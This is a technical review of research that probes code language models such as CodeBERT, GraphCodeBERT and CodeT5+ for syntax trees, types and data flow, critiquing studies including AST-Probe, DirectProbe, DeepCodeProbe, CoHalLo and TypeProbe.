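A baseline that mixes in nearby tokens would be harder to beat. Hewitt and Manning built one for English by replacing each word's embedding with a weighted average of all the embeddings in the sentence, where the weight halves with each step away from the word. It recovered 51.7% of the correct tree edges, only slightly more than the 48.9% from linking each word to the next.

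Nearby tokens might help much more in code. For example, the `def` two places before the bracket is enough to distinguish the parameter list in `def f(a):` from the argument list in `f(a)`. A baseline given two or three tokens on each side would show how much of CodeBERT's gain comes from these tokens. The rest would have to come from longer-range structure, such as the end of a long block.

### How large the subspace is

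Hernández López and colleagues also varied the dimension of the subspace. The F1 rose until the subspace had 64 to 128 dimensions, then fell. Since the hidden states have 768 dimensions, the best size is between 8.3% and 16.7% of the space. They conclude that the models use a small part of their hidden-state space for syntax, so a larger subspace brings in information about other things.

The fall is surprising because a larger subspace contains everything a smaller one does. The accuracy of Hewitt and Manning's structural probe on English levelled off instead of falling beyond 64 or 128 dimensions. Their probe could shrink unhelpful directions almost to nothing, but the AST-Probe's orthogonal constraint keeps every direction in the subspace close to full length.

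An invented example shows the effect on two gaps in `f(a) + b`. The gap between `)` and `+` should have the larger distance, because the tree splits there first:

| Gap between | Squared distance in syntactic directions | In other directions | Total | Total with the other directions scaled by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `)` and `+` | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4.03 |
| `a` and `)` | 1 | 8 | 9 | 1.08 |

The order is right when the subspace includes only the syntactic directions. When it also includes the other directions at full length, `a` and `)` are further apart and the first split cuts the call in two. A probe that could scale down the other directions would get the order right again without excluding them.

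At the full 768 dimensions, the constraint leaves the probe no choice at all about distances. If the rows of *B* are orthonormal and there are as many rows as dimensions, *B* is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), which doesn't change the length of any vector:

```
‖Bδ‖² = ‖δ‖²     when B has 768 orthonormal rows
```

The probe then has to use the raw distances between hidden states. The L2 formula in tree induction uses the same distances, and it did worse than attention. The constraint is soft, so *B* could in principle shrink some rows. But each row of length 0 adds λ, the strength of the penalty, to the loss, so reducing 768 dimensions to 128 this way would add 640λ.

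In both the explanation from Hernández López and colleagues and this alternative, the extra directions contain information unrelated to the tree, but the peak means something different in each. If the constraint causes the fall, 64 to 128 is the subspace size at which adding a direction starts to disturb the distances more than it helps. In that case, some syntactic information could well lie outside that subspace, in directions that also contain too much unrelated information.

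Limisiewicz and Mareček's English probe includes learned scaling factors. Adding such factors to the AST-Probe and repeating the test at each size would show whether the constraint causes the fall in F1. With scaling, a 768-dimensional probe can reproduce a 128-dimensional one by setting 640 factors to zero, so its F1 should stay roughly level unless it overfits or is hard to train.

The scaling factors would then give a better estimate of how much of the space the syntax occupies. If most of them ended up near zero, the syntax would lie in a small subspace, and the original estimate would be about right. If several hundred stayed large, the syntax would be spread more widely, and the peak would mostly result from the constraint.

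A simpler check, with no new probe, would be to compare the probe's labels with its distances as the subspace grows. The constraint affects distances much more than labels, because a zero in a label vector removes the effect of that direction. If the constraint causes the fall, the probe's ranking of the distances should get worse while it keeps choosing the right labels for the gaps.

In English, the scaling factors give a small subspace, but its size depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. On BERT-large, which has 1,024 dimensions, Limisiewicz and Mareček found that 189 were enough to predict tree distances as well as the whole space did, with a correlation of 0.842. When they added a penalty that pushes the factors towards zero, 76 dimensions gave a correlation of 0.835, and 21 gave 0.784.

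The rising part of the AST-Probe's curve is better evidence than the falling part. Subspaces with fewer than 64 dimensions do worse under the same constraint, so the probe needs about that many to separate the labels and rank the distances. Hewitt and Manning found a similar range, which also makes it less likely that the estimate for code comes entirely from the constraint, though they were predicting a different kind of tree.

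### Why RoBERTa scores so well

Hernández López and colleagues list RoBERTa's training data as English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of novels. Yet RoBERTa scores 0.684 in Python, higher than CodeBERTa, which was trained only on code. RoBERTa's gain over the random layers is 82% of CodeBERT's.

The listed data are incomplete. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) describes more than 160 GB of text, of which the books and Wikipedia make up only 16 GB. The rest is 76 GB of news articles, 31 GB of story-like web text, and 38 GB from OpenWebText, which contains web pages linked on Reddit with at least three upvotes. Reddit has large programming forums, so some of those pages probably contain code.

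The word counts of OpenWebText show traces of code. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, ranked the corpus's words by frequency and found `stdclass`, the name of a built-in PHP class, at about number 2,180, close to "wonderful" and "percentage". "Deprecated" and "drupal" (a publishing system written in PHP) were also unusually frequent.

These words don't show how much code there is. Sharoff lists all three as examples of bursts, where a word appears many times in a few documents. A page full of PHP error messages could produce such a burst without containing a complete function. Nobody seems to have measured the share of code in RoBERTa's training data.

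Even a small share of code in RoBERTa's training data could matter. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) estimated that 0.78% of RoBERTa's supposedly English data is in other languages, with no single one exceeding 0.15%. The more of a language the data contained, the better a probe could identify parts of speech in that language from RoBERTa's hidden states, with a correlation of 0.59 for the base model. They didn't study programming languages, but code could easily have a similar effect, and even 0.1% of RoBERTa's 160 GB of training data would be 160 MB of code.

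RoBERTa might also do well without having learned any code. English text has brackets, lists and quotation marks, and a model that predicts missing words has to keep track of which words belong together. The AST-Probe could learn from its training trees how those groupings correspond to Python's constituents. In that case, much of the F1 would reflect skills useful for any structured text.

BERT would make a good test because, according to Liu and colleagues, it was originally trained on only the books and Wikipedia text that the AST-Probe paper lists for RoBERTa. Wikipedia's programming articles contain some code, but probably far less than a collection of web pages linked from Reddit. If BERT scored close to RoBERTa in Python, exposure to code could hardly be the main explanation for RoBERTa's score. A much lower score would be harder to interpret, since BERT also had less training overall.

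RoBERTa's larger size weakens its lead over CodeBERTa as evidence that English training is enough. CodeBERTa has 84 million parameters, about two thirds as many as RoBERTa, according to *PTM4Tag+* (2024), a study of automatic tagging for Stack Overflow posts. A larger model trained on code alone might well have beaten RoBERTa.

CodeBERT is the right size for a comparison with RoBERTa, but its best version started from RoBERTa's weights. The difference of 0.067 between the two models therefore measures what further training on code added to RoBERTa, and some of CodeBERT's score of 0.751 may come from RoBERTa's earlier training on English.

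Feng and colleagues found a similar inheritance when they tested models on code search, where the model has to pick out the function that matches an English description. Their measure, the mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if the right function always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The table compares models of the same architecture, averaged over six programming languages:

| Training | Code search score |
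|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no further training on code before the task | 0.697 |
| Code only, from random weights | 0.663 |
| Code only, from RoBERTa's weights | 0.726 |
| Code and documentation, from random weights | 0.700 |
| Code and documentation, from RoBERTa's weights | 0.755 |

The last two rows use only the masked-token task. Starting from RoBERTa helps in both pairs, and RoBERTa by itself beats the model trained only on code. Some of this advantage must come from the English descriptions, which are not used in recovering a syntax tree. The AST-Probe comparison lacks models like those in the second and fourth rows, which have CodeBERT's size but none of RoBERTa's training. Probing those two would show how much syntax a model can learn from CodeSearchNet alone.

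### Whether the scores prove that the subspace exists

The AST-Probe returns a whole tree for every snippet, but about a quarter of the constituents in a typical Python tree are wrong or missing. A function with 40 constituents would have about 10 errors if precision and recall were equal. Hernández López and colleagues still write that they "prove the existence of a syntactic subspace" and that their probe can recover the whole AST.

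The average also doesn't show how often an entire tree is correct. If each constituent independently had a 75% chance of being correct, about 6% of snippets with ten constituents would have a perfect tree. But one bad split can ruin several constituents, so errors tend to occur together, and the true share could be considerably higher.

It is also unclear what result would show that the subspace does not exist. For any set of vectors, some 128-dimensional subspace gives the best F1, and even the embeddings have one that scores 0.357. The finding is therefore a difference of degree, not proof that the subspace exists. A simple probe can read most of the tree from a small subspace of the trained layers and far less from the baselines, which is still a substantial result.

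The hidden states may contain more of the tree than an F1 of 0.75 suggests, because the test gives no credit for nearly right labels and the probe has to find every label and distance with one linear map. A more flexible probe might recover more of the tree, but it would also be more likely to learn the grammar itself instead of extracting it from the hidden states.

Calling the AST-Probe's 128 dimensions "syntactic" may also be an overstatement, because some of them could simply record where a token is. When Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one probe for several tasks on BERT-large, 23 of the 126 dimensions it used for distances in the syntax tree also helped predict how far apart two words were in the sentence. The two tasks overlap because grammatically linked words are often close together. Position is just as useful for code, for example in long lists, where the heights the probe has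 to rank fall steadily from left to right.

### What the experiments leave open

Hernández López and colleagues leave it to later work to examine which constituents the probe gets wrong, which would affect how to interpret the overall score. If most errors came from confusing similar labels, such as `assignment` and `augmented_assignment`, the models' hidden states would contain nearly all of the tree's shape. Errors concentrated in long blocks and deeply nested expressions would instead suggest that the probe recovers mainly local patterns, which a few neighbouring tokens could reveal.

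The experiment also does not show what happens to the subspace when a model is trained further for a particular task. All five models had received only general training, whereas programmers mostly use models after further training. Zhang and colleagues found that such training greatly changes CodeBERT's attention links, but this does not necessarily damage the subspace.

The AST-Probe results don't show whether a model with a higher F1 is better at practical tasks. CodeBERT beats RoBERTa on both the AST-Probe and code search, but its further training on code could have improved each score independently. Comparing many versions of one model, saved during its training, would be more informative than comparing five models that differ in size, data and training tasks.

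## Later uses of the AST-Probe method

Three later studies applied the AST-Probe's approach to new problems. DeepCodeProbe adapts the probe's tree encoding to small models built for a single task, CoHalLo uses recovered trees to find faulty lines of code, and TypeProbe looks for types instead of syntax. None of them reports a constituent F1, so their results can't be compared with GraphCodeBERT's 0.755 in Python.

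### DeepCodeProbe: small models that receive the tree

Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024), in *DeepCodeProbe*, studied four models that are not transformers:

| Model | Input | Task | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST-NN | AST, cut into statements | Finding duplicated code | C, Java |
| FuncGNN | Control-flow graph | Finding duplicated code | Java |
| SummarizationTF | AST | Describing code in English | Java |
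| CodeSumDRL | AST and text of the code | Describing code in English | Python |

A control-flow graph shows which line of a program can run after which. All four models receive a tree or graph as input, whereas CodeBERT must infer the syntax from a flat sequence. DeepCodeProbe therefore tests whether a model retains a structure it was given.

The authors kept the names *d*, *c* and *u* for the three lists but changed what they contain. They argue that lists built from the binary tree would be too long for such small models, since a probe might have to predict over 4,000 numbers from an input of 128. They instead number the nodes of the original tree level by level from the top. For `f(a) + b`, this gives:

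| Position (*d*) | Node (*u*) | Children (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `binary_operator` | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | `call` | 5, 6 |
| 3 | `+` | none |
| 4 | `b` | none |
| 5 | `f` | none |
| 6 | `argument_list` | 7, 8, 9 |
| 7 | `(` | none |
| 8 | `a` | none |
| 9 | `)` | none |

The lists determine the tree, but *d* contributes almost nothing, because it runs from 1 to 9 for every tree with nine nodes.

The probe also differs in that it has its own hidden layer and neither projects the vectors onto a subspace nor compares neighbouring tokens. Its results therefore can't confirm or refute the existence of a syntactic subspace.

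The probe did badly on the full lists for most models. Majdinasab and colleagues then tried two easier targets, whether each node has any children and what its label is. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

| Model | *d* | *c* | *u* | Has children? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST-NN, C | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 99.2 | 62.1 |
| AST-NN, Java | 8.3 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 97.5 | 61.3 |
| FuncGNN | 43.4 | 98.5 | 39.3 | | |
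| SummarizationTF | 13.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 61.0 |
| CodeSumDRL | 41.6 | 33.9 | 28.1 | 43.2 | 32.0 |

They conclude that these models learn abstract features of the syntax but don't represent all of it. This conclusion is plausible, but the numbers only weakly support either part of it.

The 8.7% accuracy for *d* in AST-NN is suspiciously low. The published algorithm numbers the statements of each snippet 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a probe could predict *d* correctly from the number of statements alone. Failure on such an easy target suggests a problem with the probe or with how accuracy was measured.

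The high scores also need a baseline. In `f(a) + b`, six of the nine nodes have no children, so always answering that a node has no children would score 67%. Majdinasab and colleagues report no baseline of this kind. If CodeSumDRL's 43.2% was counted node by node, it is below the 50% that always giving the more common answer would guarantee. FuncGNN's 98.5% is for the links in the control-flow graph that it receives as input.

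Making the models larger didn't change much. CodeSumDRL's accuracy on *d* rose from 41.6% to 50.4% with a 1,024-unit encoder, then fell to 43.7% with 4,096 units. AST-NN improved slightly and then fell back, and the other two models hardly changed.

### How the authors validated DeepCodeProbe

The validation used pairs of near-identical snippets, called clones. Majdinasab and colleagues first used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, to check that clones have more similar *d*, *c* and *u* lists than unrelated snippets do. For AST-NN in Java, the average similarity of *c* was 50% for clones and 16% for other pairs. They also report a similarity of −11% for *d* in CodeSumDRL. Lists of positive positions can't have a negative cosine similarity, so the team must have transformed the numbers before comparing them.

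They then compared the models' own vectors before and after training. Similarity between clones rose in every model, which they take as confirmation that the vectors contain something learned. Similarity between unrelated snippets rose as well, so the gap between the two is more informative:

| Model | Gap before training (points) | Gap after training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AST-NN, C | 2.9 | 8.5 |
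| AST-NN, Java | −0.1 | 16.3 |
| FuncGNN | 7.4 | 13.6 |
| SummarizationTF | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| CodeSumDRL | 5.5 | 7.4 |

Training made clones harder to tell from other pairs for SummarizationTF. In the other models, a wider gap between clones and other pairs does not necessarily come from syntax, because clones not only have similar trees but also do the same thing.

The most useful check would be to train the same probe on untrained copies of the models, as Hernández López and colleagues did with random layers. Majdinasab and colleagues describe this check in their method but report no accuracies for it.

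### CoHalLo: finding faulty lines

A language model can write code that runs but doesn't do what the user asked, which Jia and colleagues call a code hallucination. Their method, CoHalLo, tries to find the lines responsible:

1. Fine-tune a code model, such as CodeBERT, to classify whole snippets as hallucinated or not.
2. Use a probe based on the AST-Probe to rebuild a syntax tree from the fine-tuned model's hidden states.
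3. Look for each subtree of the rebuilt tree in the parser's tree. It matches only if all its nodes are the same and in the same order.
4. For each match, give every token in the subtree 1 point, or 1.5 points if the subtree is a control structure such as an `if` statement or a loop.
5. Add up the points on each line and rank the lines, with the highest score as the most likely to be faulty.

If the probe rebuilds `f(a) + b` perfectly, the three subtrees contribute 6, 4 and 3 points, so the expression scores 13. If its only mistake is the label of the `argument_list`, the score is 0, because the two larger subtrees also contain that mistake.

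Jia and colleagues treat correctly recovered code as the most suspicious. They reason that fine-tuning strengthens features relevant to hallucinations and suppresses the rest, so the syntax that remains should indicate where the fault is. They don't test this assumption. In their conclusion, they instead say that discrepancies between the trees reveal the faulty lines, although the published algorithm gives no points for discrepancies.

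The data came from six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which each wrote five answers to 500 programming problems. Twenty annotators checked the 15,000 answers and marked the faulty lines in 6,683 of them. The fine-tuned models did well at the first step, classifying whole snippets, with F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.86.

The table shows how well CoHalLo then located the faulty lines:

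| Fine-tuned model | Faulty line ranked first | Faulty line in top 5 | Faulty line in top 10 | Code to read to find 20% of faulty lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 42.5% | 69.0% | 76.4% | 15.7% |
| UniXcoder | 41.4% | 73.0% | 84.5% | 16.3% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 42.5% | 73.6% | 83.3% | 15.5% |
| CodeT5 | 37.9% | 67.8% | 81.0% | 15.2% |

According to the abstract, CoHalLo outperforms the baseline methods, but the results compare only these four versions of CoHalLo. The differences between them are small. All the top-1, top-5 and top-10 figures are multiples of 1/174, which suggests that the test used 174 snippets. If so, GraphCodeBERT's lead over CodeT5 in the first column is eight snippets.

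Without a baseline, the absolute scores are hard to judge. For example, in a 20-line snippet with three faulty lines, a random ranking would put a faulty line first 15% of the time, in the top five 60% of the time and in the top ten 89% of the time. Jia and colleagues don't report the typical length of a snippet or the typical number of faulty lines, so the real chance levels could be quite different.

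The last column does have a natural baseline, because reading lines in random order finds 20% of the faulty ones after about 20% of the code. CoHalLo's ranking reaches the same share after 15% to 16% of the code, a modest improvement. The improvement is larger at the top of the ranking, where the first 1% of the code contains 5% to 6% of the faulty lines.

### Whether CoHalLo supports the subspace

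Jia and colleagues assume that a syntactic subspace exists and cite the AST-Probe paper as having verified it. They neither report how accurate their rebuilt trees are nor run the probe on random weights, so CoHalLo's accuracy is not evidence for the subspace.

The fault-localization result is only weak evidence that the hidden states help to locate faults. The scoring favours lines with many tokens, deep nesting and control structures, which could be more likely to contain mistakes regardless of the model. A simple control would replace the rebuilt tree with the parser's own tree, so that every subtree matches. If this ranked the lines just as well, the hidden states would not be improving the localization.

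Hidden states can still be useful for this kind of task. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection in Automatic Code Generation*, Andriushchenko, Garaev and colleagues trained a small transformer on a language model's internal representations to identify hallucinated code, and it substantially outperformed existing methods. The representations therefore contain useful information about errors, but they could do so without containing a syntax tree.

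### TypeProbe: types in Java and Python

The types of `f(a)` and `b` determine whether `+` adds two numbers or joins two strings in `f(a) + b`, but the AST is the same in both cases. In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) tested whether code models represent such types, using ordinary linear classifiers on whole hidden states, with no trees and no projection onto a smaller subspace.

The experiments used SantaCoder, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and CodeLlama-7B. There were three sets of 90,000 programs each: Java, Python with type annotations, and Python without them. Each program defines two functions that accept different types, then calls one of them with its name partly hidden. For example, one function might add 1 to a number and the other return the length of a list, so a call with the argument 30328 must be to the first.

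The probes read the hidden state at the point where the model has to fill in the function name. They predict which function belongs there and the types of its argument and result. The eight types are strings, booleans, integers, floating-point numbers and lists of each.

Gorgone and Carcassi subtract the accuracy of an identical probe trained on random labels, and call the difference selectivity. With eight types, chance is 12.5%, so a perfect probe should score about 87.5. (One result is 91, so the random-label probe must have done slightly worse than chance.) The table shows selectivity for the types:

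| Probe trained on → tested on | Argument, SantaCoder | Argument, CodeLlama | Result, SantaCoder | Result, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java → Java | 87 | 87 | 83 | 91 |
| Python without types → same | 85 | 84 | 40 | 44 |
| Java → Python without types | 64 | 73 | 15 | 4 |
| Python without types → Java | 73 | 47 | 53 | 45 |

The probes recover the argument's type almost perfectly within one language, even without annotations. They also work fairly well across languages, which is good evidence that the models represent these types in partly the same way in Java and Python. The authors chose names and values at random for each version, so the programs share no systematic variable names.

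The evidence for result types is weaker in Python without annotations. A selectivity of 40 to 44 means an accuracy of roughly 52% to 56%, and a probe could be right about half the time by picking the result type of either of the two candidate functions. The models also don't seem to determine which function applies, since on the same programs the probe for the function's name scored only 54% for SantaCoder and 62% for CodeLlama, where chance is 50%. The hidden states may therefore contain both possible result types without showing which is correct.

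The best layers for types were 11 to 13 of SantaCoder's 24 and 14 to 18 of CodeLlama's 32, close to the middle in both models.

Gorgone and Carcassi also gave variables and functions misleading names, such as naming an integer as if it were a string. For arguments in Python without annotations, selectivity fell from 85 to 76 in SantaCoder and from 84 to 61 in CodeLlama. The probes must therefore rely partly on names to identify types, though most of the selectivity remained.

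### Interventions on types

Unlike two earlier studies, TypeProbe includes no intervention, and it states that its probes can't show whether the models use the types when they write code.

North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025), in *Beyond Syntax*, looked for attention heads that link a variable's name to its declared type across Python, Java and Go. They found such heads in three models, and probes trained on one language could usually predict the types in the others. When they switched off the heads in LLaMA 2 7B, the Python probe's accuracy on Python fell from 100% to 55%. This shows that the heads bring type information to the variable's name, but they measured only the probes' accuracy, not the effect on the code the model writes.

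Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, changed StarCoderBase's type predictions by altering its hidden states. They renamed variables and types or removed annotations until the model predicted a wrong type. They then averaged the difference between its hidden states before and after these edits, and added that average to the hidden states in the middle layers. In the 1-billion-parameter version, this corrected 90% of the errors caused by renaming types in Python and 75% in TypeScript, on programs not used to compute the average. Averages computed from one language also worked on the other.

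The same added vector corrected predictions of many different types, so it can't have contained the correct type each time. Lucchetti and Guha think it makes the model treat the task as type prediction. If so, the result is evidence that the model has a shared mechanism for predicting types, but not that it uses the specific type representations TypeProbe found.

### Which of the 2022 claims these studies test

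None of the three studies replicates the main claim of Hernández López and colleagues, that a small subspace of a transformer's hidden states contains the labelled syntax tree. Jia and colleagues assume the claim is true, while DeepCodeProbe and TypeProbe use probes that don't identify a subspace. The estimate that the subspace has 64 to 128 dimensions also remains untested.

TypeProbe gives some indirect support to the claim that syntax is easiest to recover from the middle layers, since it found the same pattern for types in larger, GPT-style models. But the published results of the three include no comparison with random layers like the one from 2022. TypeProbe's random labels show that the probe can't simply memorise arbitrary answers, but they don't show that the model learned the types in training.

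CoHalLo came closest to directly testing whether syntax survives fine-tuning, because it applied the probe to models fine-tuned for a particular task, a case the 2022 experiments left open. However, it did not report the F1 of the rebuilt trees before and after fine-tuning, which would have shown whether the syntax survives.

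## Testing hidden states without a trained classifier

Most of the probes described so far have trained parameters, so their scores depend partly on the type of probe and on how its training went. In *DirectProbe*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) trained one small network ten times on the same hidden states for a task about English prepositions, and its accuracy varied by up to 8 points between runs. They designed a method that examines the arrangement of the hidden-state vectors directly. Anand and colleagues later applied it to code models and concluded that the models lack much of the syntactic information that earlier probing studies had reported.

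### How DirectProbe works

DirectProbe needs vectors with labels. In a test for siblings, for example, each vector represents a pair of tokens, and its label records whether the two have the same parent. The algorithm groups the training vectors as follows:

1. Make every vector a cluster of its own.
2. Find the two clusters with the same label whose centres are closest.
3. Merge them, unless the merged cluster would overlap a cluster with a different label. In that case, leave them apart and try the next closest pair.
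4. Stop when no more clusters can merge.

The region a cluster covers is its convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all its points. In two dimensions, this is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. Two clusters are separate if a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) fits between their hulls. A standard optimisation program can check this in hundreds of dimensions.

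To classify a new vector, DirectProbe finds the nearest hull and predicts that cluster's label. Zhou and Srikumar compared DirectProbe with the best of 21 trained classifiers on five English tasks. DirectProbe's accuracy was less than 4 points lower on the three tasks about single words, but 4 to 9 points lower on the two about pairs of words. The tests on code all use pairs of tokens, so a good classifier would probably be more accurate on them than DirectProbe.

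### What the number of clusters means

Suppose four vectors lie on a line and their labels, in order, are A, A, B, B. DirectProbe produces two clusters, and a single cut separates the labels. If the order is A, B, B, A, the two A vectors can't merge because the B vectors lie between them. DirectProbe then produces three clusters for two labels, and no single cut separates the labels.

The same reasoning applies in any number of dimensions. If flat boundaries can separate all the labels from one another, merging vectors with the same label never causes an overlap, so the algorithm ends with one cluster per label. If it ends with more clusters than labels, at least two labels overlap.

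However, a few misplaced vectors are enough to cause an overlap. When Zhou and Srikumar tested RoBERTa-large on 17 parts of speech, they got 1,487 clusters, yet a linear classifier correctly labelled all but about 5 of the same 16,860 training words (99.97%). The cluster count shows only that flat boundaries don't separate the labels perfectly. They may still come very close. Zhou and Srikumar note that one could treat very small clusters as noise, though they kept them in their experiments.

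A low number of clusters can also be misleading, because a flat boundary can usually separate up to about twice as many points as there are dimensions, even if the labels are random. In the sibling test on code, GraphCodeBERT's vectors have 1,536 numbers per pair, so the limit is about 3,072 points, which is more than the 2,400 training pairs. The accuracy on new pairs is therefore more informative than the number of clusters.

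### Siblings, tree distances and data flow

In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, which also found that attention largely misses links between keywords and identifiers, Anand and colleagues ran DirectProbe on three tasks in Python:

- **Siblings:** whether two tokens have the same parent in the AST.
- **Tree distance:** whether two tokens are 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 edges apart.
- **Data flow:** whether a variable's value comes directly from another variable, is computed from it, or has no link to it.

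For siblings and data flow, they joined the two hidden states end to end. For tree distance, they subtracted one from the other.

In the two syntax tasks, the first token is always a keyword such as `def`, `if` or `return`. The second can be any token in one version of the task, but only an identifier in the other. The identifier version is harder to solve by recognising the tokens. For example, `def` and the colon that ends a function header always have the same parent, but an identifier is 2 edges from `def` if it is the function's name, 3 if it is a parameter, and 4 if it is a parameter with a default value. The identifier `x` is 2 edges from `if` in `if x:` and 3 in `if x == y:`.

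The table gives the accuracies in the last layer of GraphCodeBERT and of CodeT5+ 2B, a much larger encoder-decoder model:

| Label | GraphCodeBERT, keyword and any token | GraphCodeBERT, keyword and identifier | CodeT5+ 2B, keyword and any token | CodeT5+ 2B, keyword and identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 2 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Distance 3 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Distance 4 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
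| Distance 5 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Distance 6 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Clusters (5 distances) | 9 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Siblings | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Not siblings | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Clusters (2 labels) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The labels are balanced, so guessing would score 0.20 for distances and 0.50 for siblings. Each distance has only about 260 test pairs, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

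GraphCodeBERT's accuracy falls from 0.84 at distance 2 to 0.57 at distance 6. Its average over the five distances is 0.71 when the second token can be any token and 0.61 when it must be an identifier. CodeT5+ 2B averages about 0.55 in both cases. Its 0.85 for siblings is less impressive than it looks, because DirectProbe classified more than half of the non-siblings as siblings.

Data flow was easier to recover. GraphCodeBERT, which was trained on data flow, scored 0.94 and 0.93 on the two types of link and 0.71 on unlinked pairs. That training may have helped, but CodeBERT scored 0.91, 0.90 and 0.69 without it.

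Anand and colleagues conclude that the hidden states lack the information needed to distinguish types of identifier and similar syntactic structures, and that larger models do worse than smaller ones. The results show that this information is incomplete or hard to extract. But even the lowest distance accuracy in the table is about twice the chance level, so the hidden states contain much of the information. The study has no baseline with embeddings alone or random layers, so it can't show how much of the accuracy comes from training.

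The evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. CodeGen, the largest model tested at 3.7 billion parameters, averaged 0.57 on distances to any token, well below GraphCodeBERT. The two models tied at 0.61 on distances to identifiers.

### Results from earlier layers

The main results cover only the last layer, whereas the structural probe and the AST-Probe both did best in the middle layers. An appendix to the study includes some earlier layers. The table averages the accuracy over the five distances:

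| Model | Layer | Keyword and any token | Keyword and identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 5 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| CodeBERT | 12 (last) | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 5 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 12 (last) | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| UniXcoder | 5 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| UniXcoder | 12 (last) | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| CodeT5+ 2B | 10 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| CodeT5+ 2B | last | 0.56 | 0.55 |

All four models do better in the earlier layer, and the difference is very large for UniXcoder. Results from the last layer therefore understate how much syntax the models represent. CodeT5+ 2B still does worse than the three smaller models at the earlier layers. For pairs with any token, it is 0.10 behind CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT at those layers, compared with 0.15 in the last layer. For pairs with identifiers, the gap doesn't shrink.

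### Whether the encoding is linear

Anand and colleagues found more clusters than labels in most of their tests. They infer that the models encode syntax and data flow nonlinearly, so simple probes are not enough to study them. Their tables give several reasons to doubt this inference.

Some of the tests produced no extra clusters. For distances between keywords and identifiers, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT have exactly five clusters at layer 5. CodeT5+ 2B also has exactly five in its last layer, although its accuracy there is low.

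Many of the extra clusters are also tiny. In the data-flow task, the last layers of CodeBERT, UniXcoder, CodeT5 and PLBART each have four clusters for three labels, and the fourth cluster contains only one of the 3,600 pairs. The team used the same pairs for every model, so it may be the same pair each time. In GraphCodeBERT's sibling test, the two extra clusters contain 1 and 53 of the 2,400 pairs. Its nine distance clusters are a larger departure, but 88% of the pairs are still in the largest cluster for their label.

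The inference has a more basic problem, because a property of a *pair* of tokens can require a curved boundary even if each token's hidden state encodes its position in the tree linearly.

Take `f(a) + b`, and suppose that one number in each hidden state is 0 for the children of `argument_list` and 1 for the tokens directly under `binary_operator`. A linear probe could read each token's parent from that number. Joining the numbers for two tokens gives the following pairs:

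| Example | Joined numbers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `(` and `a` | (0, 0) | siblings |
| `+` and `b` | (1, 1) | siblings |
| `a` and `+` | (0, 1) | not siblings |
| `+` and `a` | (1, 0) | not siblings |

These are the corners of a square, with matching labels at opposite corners, so no straight line separates siblings from non-siblings. DirectProbe produces three clusters for the two labels. Each token's encoding is as simple as possible, so the extra cluster comes from comparing two tokens.

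The tree-distance task has a similar problem. Anand and colleagues subtract the hidden states because, as in the structural probe, the squared length of the difference can match the tree distance. Suppose the match is perfect along a single direction. Pairs at distance 2 then have differences of 1.41 or −1.41, and pairs at distance 4 have differences of 2 or −2. The distance-2 pairs lie between the two groups of distance-4 pairs, so DirectProbe again produces three clusters for two labels. With more dimensions, the differences form nested shells, one for each distance, which flat boundaries generally can't separate. DirectProbe can therefore produce extra clusters even when a structural probe recovers the distances perfectly.

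These results are also compatible with a syntactic subspace. An extra cluster does rule out a subspace where flat boundaries perfectly separate the labels of the pairs, because a point inside the convex hulls of two clusters stays inside both after projection. But the AST-Probe of Hernández López and colleagues doesn't need such boundaries. It ranks squared lengths within the subspace, and even an imperfect score can show that the subspace contains most of the tree.

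The accuracies have the same weakness as tree induction from hidden states, because DirectProbe measures distance in all dimensions, not only those that encode syntax. Anand and colleagues also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep nearby vectors close together. The tokens grouped by type, with brackets near brackets and names near names, rather than by tree structure, though a smaller subspace of the hidden states could still reflect that structure.

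Training both kinds of probe on the same hidden states is a more direct test of linearity. Troshin and Chirkova (2022) did this in *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*. Their linear probes and three-layer networks scored about the same on every task except data flow, where the networks were clearly better. This exception fits the argument about pairs, because the data-flow probe also received two tokens' vectors joined end to end.

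### The inference about program flow

Anand and colleagues argue that attention doesn't connect an `if` or `while` to the expression after it, and that the hidden states don't show what form that expression takes. Because the expression often determines which part of a program runs next, a model would be unable to work out which path the program takes, or what the program does. They suggest that this could be a fundamental limitation of transformers on coding tasks.

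The conclusion doesn't follow from the probe results. Even in GraphCodeBERT's last layer, DirectProbe identified distances of 2 and 3 between keywords and identifiers with accuracies of 0.79 and 0.68, so the hidden states do contain some information about the form of the expression. A model could also store that information in other tokens, such as the comparison operator, or combine it over several layers.

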